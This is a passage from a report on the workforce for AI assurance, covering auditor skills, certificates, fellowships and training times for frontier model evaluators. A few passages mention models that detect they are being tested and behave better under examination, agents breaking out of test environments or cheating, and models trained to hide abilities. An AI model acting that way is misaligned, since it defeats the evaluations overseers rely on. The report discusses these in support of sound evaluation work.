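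A framework built from job advertisements is a good guide to what employers want now. Most employers use AI that someone else built, so the advertisements are likely to ask for people who can run a governance programme, and there are too few frontier evaluators for them to appear often. Assurance is one of the framework's eight categories. The association hopes to eventually link its profiles to levels of competence and to courses, but Casovan says the market has to mature first. Until then, employers can use the framework to write job descriptions but not to tell beginners from experts.

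SFIA, an international skills framework for digital work, has seven levels, which run from following instructions to setting strategy. SFIA has mapped a set of AI job profiles, known as CWA 18398, to these levels. It treats AI assurance as responsibilities shared by engineering, operations, governance and independent oversight, and warns that a job title such as "AI auditor" does not establish who is accountable for what.

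Britain is still writing its framework. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) announced the plan, and a government-backed consortium took over the work in June 2026. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) says the framework will describe good practice across different assurance roles. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* says the consortium intends to finish the framework within its first year and to consider existing ones for cybersecurity, data science and internal audit. Those fields would cover security, statistics, interviewing and record-checking well, but not elicitation, which the consortium will have to learn about from people who test frontier models.

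### Why skills go out of date

Many people who audit AI learned on predictive models, which take a fixed set of facts and return a score or a category. Typically, such a model might rank job applicants. New York City requires bias audits of programs that do this, and the central calculation is short. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the share of that group the program selects by the highest share selected from any group. If the program selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The same applicant gets the same score each time, and it is clear which decision the program is meant to make.

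A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a changed spelling or a synonym can noticeably alter its answer. People also use one model for thousands of purposes, so the auditor first has to decide what to examine. Groves and colleagues conclude that auditors of language models need to be good at writing prompts and at checking whether a result survives small changes to them. An auditor who has spent ten years computing impact ratios may have no experience with either task.

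Agents changed the work again, because an agent might take 200 steps to finish a task and go wrong at any of them, so the final answer reveals only part of what happened. A practitioner told Groves and colleagues that the methods for evaluating agents and those for earlier generative models are "80% non-overlapping". That is one person's estimate from 2025, but measurements of one widely used technique also suggest that older methods work less well on agents. Evaluators had learned to save money on question-and-answer tests by asking only a small selection of the questions. On a test called MMLU, 100 well-chosen questions could replace the full 14,000 with an error of about 2%. Hugging Face reports that evaluators could cut computing for this kind of test by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, the largest reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5, and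 for tests in which the system has to train another model, there is no general method. An evaluator who kept using the old method would get unreliable rankings without any warning.

Another skill has become less useful because some models detect signs that they are being tested. The problem resembles the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, when American regulators found that many of the company's diesel cars contained software that made their emissions look better under test conditions. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can pick up cues about who is asking without anyone having intended it, as Transluce's experiment with AI lab employees showed. Reading a newer model's reasoning doesn't reveal this. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

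Evaluators have a harder job now that a reassuring score has at least two explanations: the model behaves well in general, or it does so only when it appears to be under examination. Chiodo thinks auditors should sample what the model does when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt objects that reading random conversations can't warn anyone about a problem that hasn't happened yet. Each is right about what the other's method misses, so an audit team probably needs people who can do both. It also needs someone willing to write in the report that the team still can't be sure which explanation is correct.

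Other skills last much longer. An auditor who can get an honest answer from a nervous manager can still do so after the next model release, and the statistics of repeated trials have not changed. The skills that go out of date fastest are those tied to a particular kind of model, such as knowing which prompts and scaffolds bring out its abilities. This suggests that a profession should teach interviewing, statistics and audit judgement once and thoroughly, and expect members to keep relearning the rest.

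Existing arrangements for keeping up are slow. The IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge*, the syllabus for its AI governance certificate, is reviewed every year, and candidates get at least 90 days' notice of any change. A method that appears just after one review could take about 15 months to reach the exam. Under ISO/IEC 42006, an auditor applying at the end of 2026 could count audits from early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Reporting from the European conference of ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, Shepherd (2026) writes in *Inside ISACA's race to help its members stay current* that members have to move faster than ever to keep up.

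Faster revision also has a drawback. One practitioner interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that a certificate has to be general enough to stay valid as the field changes and precise enough to mean something. Groves and colleagues suggest certifying people in modules, so that an auditor could keep a qualification in risk management and retake only the part on agents.

Audit findings go out of date, as auditors' skills do. Kalkar and colleagues want checks to continue after release, in addition to the new review that a changed model needs. If regulators followed this advice, the few people who know the newest methods would also have to keep redoing finished work.

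### What AI tools can take over

AI already does some of the most laborious work. Evaluators use standard software to run thousands of tests unattended, and often have a language model grade the answers. PaperBench, an OpenAI test in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, has 8,316 marking criteria. According to Hugging Face's figures, grading a full attempt with OpenAI's o3-mini model costs about $1,320, or 16 cents a criterion. A human expert who spent five minutes on each criterion would need 693 hours, or about 17 working weeks.

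Using o1, a larger model, as the grader would raise the cost of grading from $66 to about $830 per paper, so somebody has to decide whether the cheaper grader is good enough. Automation also turns a shortage of people partly into a shortage of money. A complete PaperBench evaluation costs about $9,500, less than two weeks' pay at the bottom of METR's advertised range. Repeating it eight times to get a reliable result would cost about $76,000, or 14 weeks' pay. Hugging Face warns that academics, journalists and government institutes now often run out of budget before they run out of expertise.

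Groves and colleagues describe dashboards that collect a company's data and automatically write a report on whether the company complies with laws such as the EU's AI Act. A language model could also compare thousands of internal documents and flag those that contradict each other. That would help an auditor decide whom to interview but would not replace the interviews.

AI still has difficulty deciding what to test. METR's researchers had models design evaluations for them and found none useful. Agents have also had trouble following instructions, which is a serious fault in an auditor. In HAL's analysis, agents broke explicit instructions in their final answers on more than 60% of the tasks they failed. Those runs date from 2025 and early 2026, so newer models may well do better. Even then, a human would need to sign the conclusion, because readers rely on an auditor partly because the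 auditor has something to lose by being wrong.

The case for automation as an answer to the staffing shortage is still strong, because checking work is usually quicker than doing it. An expert can mark a random sample of the 8,316 grades instead of repeating them all. If a share *p* of all grades is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* grades contains no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *n* at 59 and *p* at one in twenty, that chance is just under 5%. So if all 59 grades were correct, about five hours of marking would give 95% confidence that fewer than one grade in twenty is wrong.

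The errors auditors fear most are rare, so checking for them takes a long time. To have the same confidence that fewer than one grade in a hundred is wrong, the expert must check 299 grades, which takes about 25 hours. For one in a thousand, the expert must check 2,995 grades, which takes 250 hours, more than a third of the time the tool was supposed to save. A grader that misses only the log in which an agent broke out of its test environment would easily pass the shorter checks. The checker must also be able to do the grading, since somebody who can't tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one will approve both.

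Forensic science has a partial remedy. Kalkar and colleagues recommend the proficiency tests that forensic laboratories use, and suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work without telling them. An audit team could test its software the same way, by planting 50 logs that contain known cheating among thousands of ordinary ones and counting how many the software finds. This is much quicker than waiting for random sampling to turn up a rare failure. But the team can plant only the kinds of cheating it already knows about, and it would have to make new examples whenever the models changed, which takes the same skill as designing a test.

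In the previous section's illustrative headcount, ten developers needed 40 field staff. That would fall to 28 if AI halved the labour of every evaluation, or to 31 if checking the tools took up a quarter of the time saved. If AI did all the evaluation work and nobody checked it, the annual company audits would still need 16 people. Automation could make the shortage much less severe, but the remaining staff would have to be better on average than the staff needed without it. They would spend their time on interviews, test design, difficult judgements and catching the software's rare mistakes.

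Such people usually learn by doing the routine work first. A junior evaluator who has read a thousand logs knows what an odd one looks like. If AI tools read all the logs, organisations will still have to give trainees some to read, and the headcount above does not include the time this takes.

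## Certificates for AI auditors and what they test

Several organisations already offer certificates in AI auditing. The three in the table below all have multiple-choice exams, and none requires candidates to test a model. Candidates can prepare in days or weeks. Certification could therefore quickly produce more people who check companies' procedures, but it would do little to reduce the shortage of people who can test frontier models.

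### The main certificates

ISACA launched its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) certificate in May 2025 for existing auditors. Candidates need either ISACA's older qualification, Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA), or one of the accounting and internal audit qualifications ISACA lists and a job in IT audit or advice.

The IAPP offers the AI Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate. It announced the exam in March 2024 (IAPP, 2024), and its *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024) sets no entry requirements. Groves and colleagues class the certificate as a scheme for staff who manage AI inside a company. Holders may be more likely to commission an audit than to carry one out.

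Other firms certify lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. A lead auditor heads the team that checks whether a company's procedures meet the standard. One of these firms, PECB, operates in more than 150 countries. Under its *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Candidate Handbook*, people can sit the exam without taking a course, but they can't call themselves lead auditors until they have enough experience.

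Most of the figures in the table come from the issuers' own material, including ISACA's candidate guide and IAPP's *AIGP Exam*. Three come from training companies. Digicomp's *PECB Certified ISO/IEC 42001 Auditor* gives the length of PECB's exam, NobleProg gives the credits for PECB's course, and Training Camp's *What is AAIA* gives the hours needed to renew the AAIA.

| | AAIA (ISACA) | AIGP (IAPP) | ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor (PECB) |
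|---|---|---|---|
| Start | May 2025 | March 2024 | By 2024 |
| Entry requirements | CISA, or a listed audit or accounting qualification and a relevant job | None | Secondary education, five years' work (two in AI management) and 300 hours of audit work |
| Study | Official online course of about 11 hours | At least 30 hours advised | Optional course worth 31 professional-development credits |
| Exam | 90 questions in 150 minutes; pass mark 450 on a scale from 200 to 800 | 100 questions in 165 minutes, 15 of them unscored | 80 questions in 180 minutes, open book; pass mark 70% |
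| Exam and application fees | $509 for members, $649 for others | $649 for members, $799 for others | $1,500 without the course |
| Renewal | Every three years, with 30 hours of continuing education | Every two years, with 20 credits and, for non-members, $250 | Every three years, with continuing education and $120 a year |

The three candidate guides do not give the number of certified AI auditors. An experienced IT auditor could finish ISACA's course in two working days, and IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends less than a week of full-time study. PECB's 300 hours of audit work amount to about seven and a half working weeks.

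Groves and colleagues name three other providers. ForHumanity and BABL AI train and certify auditors under their own programmes, and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors offers training and a code of conduct. BABL AI also carries out audits, so it may compete for work with people it has certified. Groves and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about who should run certification, and many suggested their own organisation.

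### The first day of a frontier evaluation

According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, 33% of the exam (about 30 questions) is on AI governance and risk, 46% (about 41) is on AI operations, and 21% (about 19) is on auditing tools and techniques. Techniques for testing AI are one of seven topics under operations, so they would account for about six questions if all seven had equal weight.

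ISACA also lists 23 tasks that the exam covers, and 21 of them begin with the word "evaluate", which ISACA mostly uses to mean "review". Twelve of the tasks are reviews of a company's policies, controls or management programmes, such as those for handling privacy or tracking changes to its systems. The task closest to testing a model is evaluating algorithms and models to ensure that they fit the company's objectives and policies.

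Someone with this certificate could do work that a team of engineers might easily neglect. Suppose they join a team testing whether a new model could help with a cyberattack. On the first day they could find out who at the developer is responsible for that risk and who can approve a release. They should know how to check that the version the team has received is the one the developer intends to release. They could also ask who can switch off the model's guardrails, plan which incident reports to sample, and organise the evidence so that another auditor could follow it.

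The certificate is no evidence that its holder could help colleagues with the rest of the day's work, which would include building the scaffold, reading logs, deciding how many times to repeat each task and judging whether the model's attack code would work on a real network. ISACA accepts that AI auditors need to know data science, statistics and mathematics, and the exam outline includes sampling and data analytics. But candidates cannot bring a calculator or paper, so the exam probably involves little actual analysis.

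ISACA designed the AAIA for IT auditors, most of whom will never see a frontier model before its release, and it seems reasonable for them. But a client or lawmaker who sees the title "Advanced in AI Audit" could wrongly assume that the holder can do a frontier evaluator's job.

Elicitation would be hard to test with multiple-choice questions. Computer security has a more suitable exam. Candidates for the Offensive Security Certified Professional certificate get almost 24 hours to break into machines on a practice network, and then another day to write a report. An examiner of AI evaluators could train a model to hide a known ability and give candidates a day to bring it out. The examiner would know the right answer, unlike in a real evaluation. Such an exam would cost much more to run than a multiple-choice test, and the examiner would need a new model whenever candidates began to share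 the solution.

### Checking a process and testing a model

To audit a developer's procedure for assessing whether its model could help with cyberattacks, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor reads the procedure, checks that someone with the authority to do so approved it, and looks for records showing that staff carried out each assessment on time. The auditor then samples a few assessments and interviews the people who wrote them. An evaluator tests the model itself by giving it a network to attack.

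A company can do well on one examination and badly on the other. It might assess the risk every month and have each assessment properly signed, but use a test too easy to reveal anything. An auditor who checked only that the assessments took place would find nothing wrong. A start-up with no written procedures would fail an audit of its procedures even if its model were harmless. Some interviewees told Groves and colleagues that the link between good processes and safe AI is tenuous.

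Still, a client can learn from a process audit whether a company has a sound testing procedure. A company that has one will probably test the next version of its model too, whereas a model evaluation applies to only one version. Frontier developers need both, but the lead-auditor certificates cover only process audits.

PECB's exam shows that such a certificate has little to do with models. Of its 80 questions, 60 are about how to plan, conduct, close and manage audits, eight are about the standard's requirements, and 12 cover the principles of AI management, including basic concepts such as machine learning and neural networks. In a sample case from the handbook, an audit team finds documents without version numbers or approval dates, and the candidate has to say how serious the finding is. Another question asks whether the team was right to report its conclusions only verbally. A management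 system auditor should know the answers, but they would not help anyone judge what the company's AI can do.

The 70% pass mark is not very demanding either. Each question has three possible answers, and candidates may consult the standard, the course materials and their own notes. Someone who knew 44 of the 80 answers and guessed the other 36 would on average get 12 guesses right, enough to pass with 56. Keeping out unqualified people therefore depends heavily on the experience requirements.

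### Which certificates have outside backing

In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported that the quality of existing certificates in AI assurance was difficult to judge. None came from an organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

Some certificates for AI auditors are now accredited. PECB (2026) announced that UKAS had extended PECB's accreditation on 18 August 2026 to cover two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, one for lead auditors and one for people who set up AI management systems. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026), issued on 3 November, lists both. The main American accreditor, ANAB, has done the same for TRECCERT, a smaller rival whose lead-auditor certificate costs €699, or €519 at its introductory price.

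The British finding may have been too broad even in 2025. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2023) already listed PECB as a certifier of auditors in information security and quality management, and PECB's handbook for AI lead auditors dates from 2024. PECB, a UKAS-accredited body, was therefore probably issuing an AI audit certificate by the time of the finding. UKAS had not yet assessed that certificate, and the department was right that clients had no accredited AI certificate to rely on.

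Accreditation is better evidence of how an issuer runs its certification scheme than of a holder's skills. PECB and TRECCERT both had to meet ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. It requires an issuer to base its exam on an analysis of the job, run the exam securely and impartially, and make holders renew their certificates. Leanie Du Toit, a director at UKAS, said accreditation gives assurance that PECB operates the schemes "competently, consistently and impartially". Because the job here is auditing management systems, an issuer can meet all these requirements with an exam that doesn't test the skills needed for a frontier AI evaluation.

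ISACA's AAIA and the IAPP's AIGP do not appear on their issuers' lists of accredited certificates. ISACA's 2025 candidate guide lists four of its older certificates as accredited under ISO/IEC 17024, and the IAPP lists four privacy certificates. Both AI certificates are fairly new, so accreditation may come later.

Clients can also confuse this kind of accreditation with the kind that lets a firm certify companies. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025) reports that BSI, the British standards body, was the first to get UKAS accreditation for certifying companies' AI management systems. That accreditation doesn't cover the lead-auditor qualification BSI offers individuals, which has no formal prerequisites.

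### The case for and against certifying individuals

The British government thinks that certifying or registering individuals is the most promising way to improve AI assurance in the near term. It suggests starting with auditors because auditing is more mature than the rest of the field. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed by Groves and colleagues also saw some benefit in certification or accreditation. One thought that companies would feel safer adopting AI if they could hire evaluators from a certified pool. Certification could also help small audit firms that lack a well-known name to reassure clients.

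The most immediate objection is that clients can't tell a good certificate from a bad one. An interviewee with a stake in certification admitted that some certificates "just look nice" while others show real ability, and that it is hard to tell which are which. For example, PECB requires five years' work experience for its lead-auditor title. GSDC's *ISO 42001 Lead Auditor Success Kit* describes a 40-question exam with a pass mark of 65%, and advertises the certificate at half price in a flash sale. A client who sees "ISO 42001 Lead Auditor" on two CVs would have to look up both issuers to know what each title means.

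More titles for AI auditors are coming, including "PECB Certified AI Auditor", which PECB has applied to register as a trade mark (UK Intellectual Property Office, *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/035*, 2026). The public is also confused about certificates for AI products: in a British survey cited by Groves and colleagues, 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need a certificate before they can go on sale.

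Accreditation helps because a client can check one official list instead of comparing dozens of exams. But the client has to know that the list exists and that it covers only some of an issuer's certificates. A regulator could make checking much easier by naming the certificates it accepts for each kind of audit.

Another objection is that experienced people have little reason to sit an exam. One interviewee said many people "in the trenches" already had plenty of expertise and did not need another certificate. Groves and colleagues warn that a certificate could then become a sign of inexperience.

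A made-up example shows how this could happen. There are 100 experienced auditors and 100 beginners, and 90% of the experienced auditors and half of the beginners would pass a certification exam. If only 10 experienced auditors and 80 beginners take it, 9 of the experienced auditors and 40 of the beginners pass. Only 18% of certified auditors are then experienced, compared with 60% of those without a certificate, so a client would do better to choose someone uncertified. If all 200 have to take the exam, 64% of those who pass are experienced, compared with 17% of those who fail.

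The exam is equally hard whether or not it is compulsory, so a voluntary certificate may fail where a compulsory one would work. A government that didn't want to make the exam compulsory could offer registration, in which an official body assesses the skills and experience people already have. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists this as an alternative to certification. It would suit an experienced evaluator who has no time to study for a test of basic concepts. The AAIA avoids part of the problem by admitting only people who already have an auditing or accounting qualification, though that qualification need not involve AI.

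Critics also point out that the content goes out of date. The IAPP originally expected to review its AI syllabus every six months, but now does so once a year. One IAPP update added AI laws other than the EU's AI Act, inserted the word "system" where the syllabus had mentioned only models, and gave more examples. These are useful corrections, but an evaluator's methods can change far more than that in a year. AAIA holders never have to retake the exam, according to *Certification* on O*NET OnLine, a US government careers site. They can keep renewing through continuing education instead.

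Groves and colleagues note that a certificate can also become obsolete if it trains people to apply a statute that lawmakers later repeal or rewrite. Audit skills stay useful longer, which is a good defence of the audit sections of the AAIA and PECB exams but a weaker one of a certificate meant to show that somebody can test the newest models.

Another danger, which Groves and colleagues consider potentially more harmful, is that certificate holders may overestimate their abilities. An auditor with a general certificate might approve an AI system for a hospital without understanding the medical risks. Refusing to certify anyone wouldn't prevent this, since uncertified people can make the same mistake. A certificate that stated which kinds of system the holder could assess would at least warn the client.

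Neither Groves and colleagues nor the issuers cite any study that links one of these certificates to better audits. ISACA's guide mentions studies that rate its certificates among the best-paid in IT, but high pay could reflect demand for the title or the experience that holders already had. Researchers could test the link by giving certified and uncertified auditors the same company file, with a known set of planted faults, and counting how many each group found. They would need to match the groups by experience, or they might credit the exam with skills that people had learned at work.

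### Layers and modules

Two changes to certificates could address several of these objections. One practitioner interviewed by Groves and colleagues suggested separate certificates for newcomers and experienced auditors. Groves and colleagues themselves recommend modular tracks so that people can show what they specialise in, much as pharmacists can get certificates in specialist areas.

PECB already certifies auditors at different levels. Someone who has passed the lead-auditor exam but has no experience can become a Provisional Auditor. An Auditor needs two years' work experience, one of them in AI management, and 200 hours of audit work. The requirements rise to five years and 300 hours for a Lead Auditor, and to ten years and 1,000 hours for a Senior Lead Auditor. These levels give beginners a way in and show clients roughly how experienced an auditor is, although clients who overlook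 the word "Provisional" could overestimate a beginner's experience.

However, all four levels have the same exam, so auditors earn the higher titles through longer experience, without being tested on more advanced skills. A Senior Lead Auditor also needs seven years in AI management. Anyone who qualifies at the end of 2026 must have started by the end of 2019, when few people had worked with language models. That experience may help an auditor interview a company's managers, but it doesn't show that the auditor can assess an AI agent.

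ISACA has moved towards specialised AI certificates. Its *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals to govern, assess and manage* announced a certificate in AI risk, to go with the AAIA and one in AI security management. A team could use the three to show that its members cover different subjects. None of them is specifically about elicitation or the design of model tests.

A modular scheme for frontier auditors could have a common core of interviewing, evidence and audit judgement, which members would pass once. Modules in law or in a subject such as biology would need occasional updates. The elicitation module would be a practical exam and might expire after a year. Team leaders could check that someone on the team held each module the job required.

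The main difficulty is that there would be very few candidates. The earlier illustrative headcount included 40 field staff for ten developers. If a quarter of them took the elicitation module each year, the issuer would have 10 candidates. An exam that cost $100,000 to develop would then cost $10,000 per person, ten times PECB's exam fee. Setting a fair pass mark would also be hard. ISACA and the IAPP both include unscored questions in their exams, a common way to test new ones, but results from 10 people would be little evidence of whether a question was any good. A government could pay for the exam, and experienced evaluators could judge each candidate's work individually, although that would take some of the scarcest people away from evaluations.

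Countries could also share the cost by accepting each other's certificates. Groves and colleagues favour this in principle, but say more research is needed on whether, for example, a certificate for auditing under Colorado's AI law could count under the EU's AI Act. Countries should find it easier to agree on a module in elicitation than on one in law, because the methods for bringing out a model's abilities don't depend on the jurisdiction.

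## University courses, fellowships and on-the-job training

None of the main certificates tests elicitation, so people who want to evaluate frontier models have to learn it elsewhere. A few universities teach parts of the work, short fellowships teach more of it, and newcomers seem to learn the hardest parts on the job from experienced colleagues. This training has far more applicants than places. Supervisors and access to unreleased models are much scarcer than applicants.

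### University teaching

The closest thing to a degree in AI evaluation is a five-month programme that began in February 2026 and is run from Valencia. A participant, writing in Safe and Trusted AI's *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*, calls it the world's first academic programme on the subject and reports that it took 40 fellows from more than 600 applicants. ValgrAI, a Valencian graduate school and research network, sponsored the programme, and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving paid for it.

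*International Programme on AI Evaluations* describes a course of ten modules. Students begin with how language models work, then study metrics, experimental method, benchmarks and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Later modules cover models' internal workings, governance and the effects of AI on society. Each module includes a small practical project. Teaching was online from February to April, at about 20 hours a week, and everyone met in Valencia for a week in May. Small teams finished by designing and carrying out their own evaluation.

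The organisers intended to turn this pilot into a full master's degree the following academic year. Their website, *AI Evaluation Programme*, describes the pilot as a foundation for "the first MSc in the field".

Stanford teaches the statistical side in more depth. Stanford University's *CS 321M* (2026) is a graduate course in AI measurement science that ran in the spring. Students do two pieces of homework in which they implement and analyse ways of measuring AI, take three quizzes and develop a new measurement method or analysis as a final project. Stanford University's *CS321M materials library* lists the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, among the methods they learn. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how difficult each question is from the same set of answers. If a language model has ability *a* and a question has difficulty *d*, the chance of a correct answer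 is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(*d* − *a*))

In the Rasch model, an AI model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. Evaluators can use such estimates to pick the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones. But the Rasch model assumes that a single ability explains all the answers, which is doubtful for an agent that needs programming skill, planning and luck to finish one task.

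A second Stanford course from the same spring, taught by Zrnic (2026), covers benchmarks, validity and overfitting, with problem sets that include mathematics and coding. Elsewhere, students may get a single lecture on evaluation, such as Minneker's (2026) *Evaluation and Benchmarking*, which covers metrics, contaminated test data, human judges and red-teaming as part of a course on language processing.

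Of these four, only the Valencia programme takes students through the whole process of testing a model, from choosing a method to reporting a study. The two Stanford courses include practical work, but mostly on measurement and analysis. Together, the Valencia and Stanford courses would suit an evaluator well, since people who learn in bootcamps tend not to learn the statistics.

### Bootcamps and fellowships

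ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week bootcamp in London that teaches programmers and scientists the engineering behind AI safety research. MATS is a longer fellowship, based mainly in Berkeley and London, in which each fellow does research under a mentor. The figures for its summer 2026 intake come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Programme in 2026 | Length | Applicants | Intake | Share of applicants |
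|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valencia | Five months, part-time | More than 600 | 40 | Under 7% |
| ARENA, May to June | Five weeks, the first optional | 571 | 27 started, 26 finished | 5% |
| MATS, summer | 12 weeks | 2,203 | 126 offers | 6% |

Only some of these people will become evaluators. MATS fellows can also work on theory, policy or computing infrastructure, and ARENA spends one week in five on evaluations.

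Two other London programmes are similar to MATS. Pivotal runs for nine weeks, has mentors from the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and offers strong projects up to six more months of funding. At LASR Labs, participants spend a week learning to choose a research project, then 12 weeks in a team writing a paper about it.

It is hard to say how many graduates go on to test frontier models. ARENA lists METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute among its alumni's employers. When its May intake finished, six of the 26 participants had a full-time job in AI safety starting within four months, but all six had accepted their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which ARENA attributes to the course or its office.

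In a 2025 survey of alumni of the MATS fellowship, most respondents worked in AI safety, though MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply. MATS's table also lists most respondents at frontier labs, and its categories overlap too much to give a count of outside evaluators. Alumni most often credited the fellowship with improving their skills (32 people) or their CV (30), followed by providing professional contacts (24) and a mentor's reference (21).

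### ARENA week by week

The table follows the syllabus that ARENA announced for October and November 2026 and matches each week to evaluation work. Applicants must already program well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. They get about eight hours of preparatory work.

| Week | What participants do | Where an evaluator would use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Deep learning (optional) | Build and train small neural networks | Talking to a developer's engineers about how they trained a model |
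| 1. Language models and their internals | Build a version of GPT-2, an early language model, and learn to read information from a model's internal activity | Looking for internal signs that a model has recognised a test, if the developer gives access |
| 2. Reinforcement learning | Train models by rewarding good results, and learn cheap ways to train a large model further | Elicitation through extra training |
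| 3. Model evaluations | Write a multiple-choice benchmark, run it on current models, then build agents and bring out their abilities | Test design, scaffolds and elicitation |
| 4. Project | Do a week of research with a mentor's guidance | Planning a study and drawing a conclusion from it |

The evaluations week starts with threat modelling, in which participants work out how an AI system could cause harm and which abilities it would need. They then use language models to help write test questions, and run them with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. After that they build an agent and try to improve its scaffold. An evaluator preparing a cyberattack test would follow much the same order but take far longer.

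Participants in the May course rated their confidence in evaluations at 3.7 out of 10 beforehand and 7.3 afterwards. Their confidence in building an agent rose from 4.5 to 8.3. ARENA did not test whether their skills had improved as much as their confidence.

Participants thought they could have learned the evaluations material on their own in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning. People who can already program can apparently learn the software side of evaluation quickly. But some participants wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation good, including how to choose baselines and judge statistical significance. They also found it hard to tell whether their work was on track. An experienced evaluator could have told them, which is probably why evaluation is easier to learn in an organisation that has several experienced evaluators.

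The ARENA syllabus does not list reading long agent logs, interviewing staff or checking governance records. The Valencia programme adds governance, more teaching on experimental method, and workshops on biological and cyber risks. Someone who took both would still have no experience of questioning a manager or negotiating access to an unreleased model.

### Learning inside an evaluation organisation

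Applicants to METR usually go through some combination of a programming test, take-home tasks, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days, according to METR's *Careers*. METR pays for the tasks and the trial where visa and other rules allow it. The trial is meant for selection and teaches candidates little, but it resembles the practical exam that the certificates lack. METR can watch a candidate do actual work, although a two-day trial can't show whether someone will notice a rare fault after a month of reading logs.

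For a time, research-assistant posts served as apprenticeships. Shortly after changing its name from ARC Evals, METR advertised for assistants to design and build tasks, try out different agents and review how they performed. This is the core work of a model evaluation, and assistants did it alongside the researchers responsible for the results. Many assistants from earlier that year had already become full-time researchers, though METR did not say how many. It was then a young organisation that needed to hire quickly, so later assistants may not have advanced as fast.

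The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) helps train people outside its own staff through its Inspect software. The examples in its *Tutorial* cover simple benchmarks, agents that use tools in a sealed-off environment, scoring and log analysis. It also provides more than 200 ready-made benchmarks. A beginner can rerun a published test to see whether the score matches, then change the scaffold to see how much the score moves, before writing a new test. ARENA and the Valencia programme both teach Inspect, so their graduates already know the software if they join an organisation that uses it.

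Some organisations that need evaluators are already helping to train them in courses run by others. Apollo Research, for example, helped with part of ARENA's evaluations chapter, as it discloses in *An Opinionated Evals Reading List*. The list recommends the appendix of a 2023 paper on autonomous tasks to beginners who want to understand agent evaluations. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, also spoke to ARENA's May intake about evaluations and careers.

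### How long it takes to become competent

Irwin reports that training people for independent verification organisations may take longer than many expect. The time depends on what counts as competent. Here, a competent person can design and run a test, or carry out one part of a company audit, and defend the result without a senior colleague checking each step. Learning to lead a whole audit would take longer.

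The following estimates combine the lengths of existing courses with an assumed period of supervised work:

- A strong programmer takes ARENA's five weeks and a 12-week fellowship, then works under supervision.
- A new PhD who programs well and already knows how to design experiments takes ARENA and skips the fellowship.
- A financial auditor who will examine company procedures spends four weeks learning about AI systems, then joins audits under supervision.
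- A financial auditor who wants to test models first spends a year on programming and mathematics, then follows the programmer's route.

The length of the supervised period is the most uncertain part. The experience of METR's early assistants suggests that it can be shorter than a year, so the table shows the total for supervised periods of three, six and twelve months.

| Starting point | 3 months supervised | 6 months supervised | 12 months supervised |
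|---|---|---|---|
| Strong programmer | 7 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| New PhD who can program | 4 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| Financial auditor, for company audits | 4 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| Financial auditor, for model testing | 19 months | 22 months | 28 months |

All the totals are estimates. Six months of supervision seems the most reasonable assumption for planning, because a frontier audit may take months and three months might not cover a whole one. If the programmer's fellowship mentor were an evaluator, the fellowship could count towards the supervised period and save nearly three months.

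The two rows for financial auditors differ by more than a year. Retraining these auditors as model testers would waste most of what they know, whereas they could use their skills in interviewing and evidence almost immediately in a company audit. A government that needed an audit team quickly would do better to pair financial auditors with programmers than to train either group to do the whole job. AI coding tools may shorten the year auditors need to learn programming, but someone who can't read the code would have trouble spotting a flawed test.

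A doctorate doesn't guarantee the shorter time. ARENA's May participants included people from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, and 12 of the 26 had or were studying for a PhD. Participants rated their skill with PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks, at 4.3 out of 10 on arrival. Those with little programming experience would need extra time before they could build a scaffold on their own.

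### What limits the number of trainees

Training programmes have no shortage of applicants. Applications to ARENA rose from about 370 for its seventh run to 571 for its eighth, while the number of people who finished fell from 29 to 26. An earlier run had 33, according to ARENA. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of the programme's summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Some people probably applied to several programmes, so the totals overstate how many want to do this work, but there are clearly many more of them than places.

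It's less clear how many applicants would be good at the work. MATS used a language model to screen and score applications, and 804 of the 2,203 applicants reached the stage where mentors considered them. Mentors ranked 189 of those. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. If mentors ranked everyone they thought capable, MATS could have grown by only half without lowering its standards. If they stopped once they had enough names, the number of capable applicants could be much larger.

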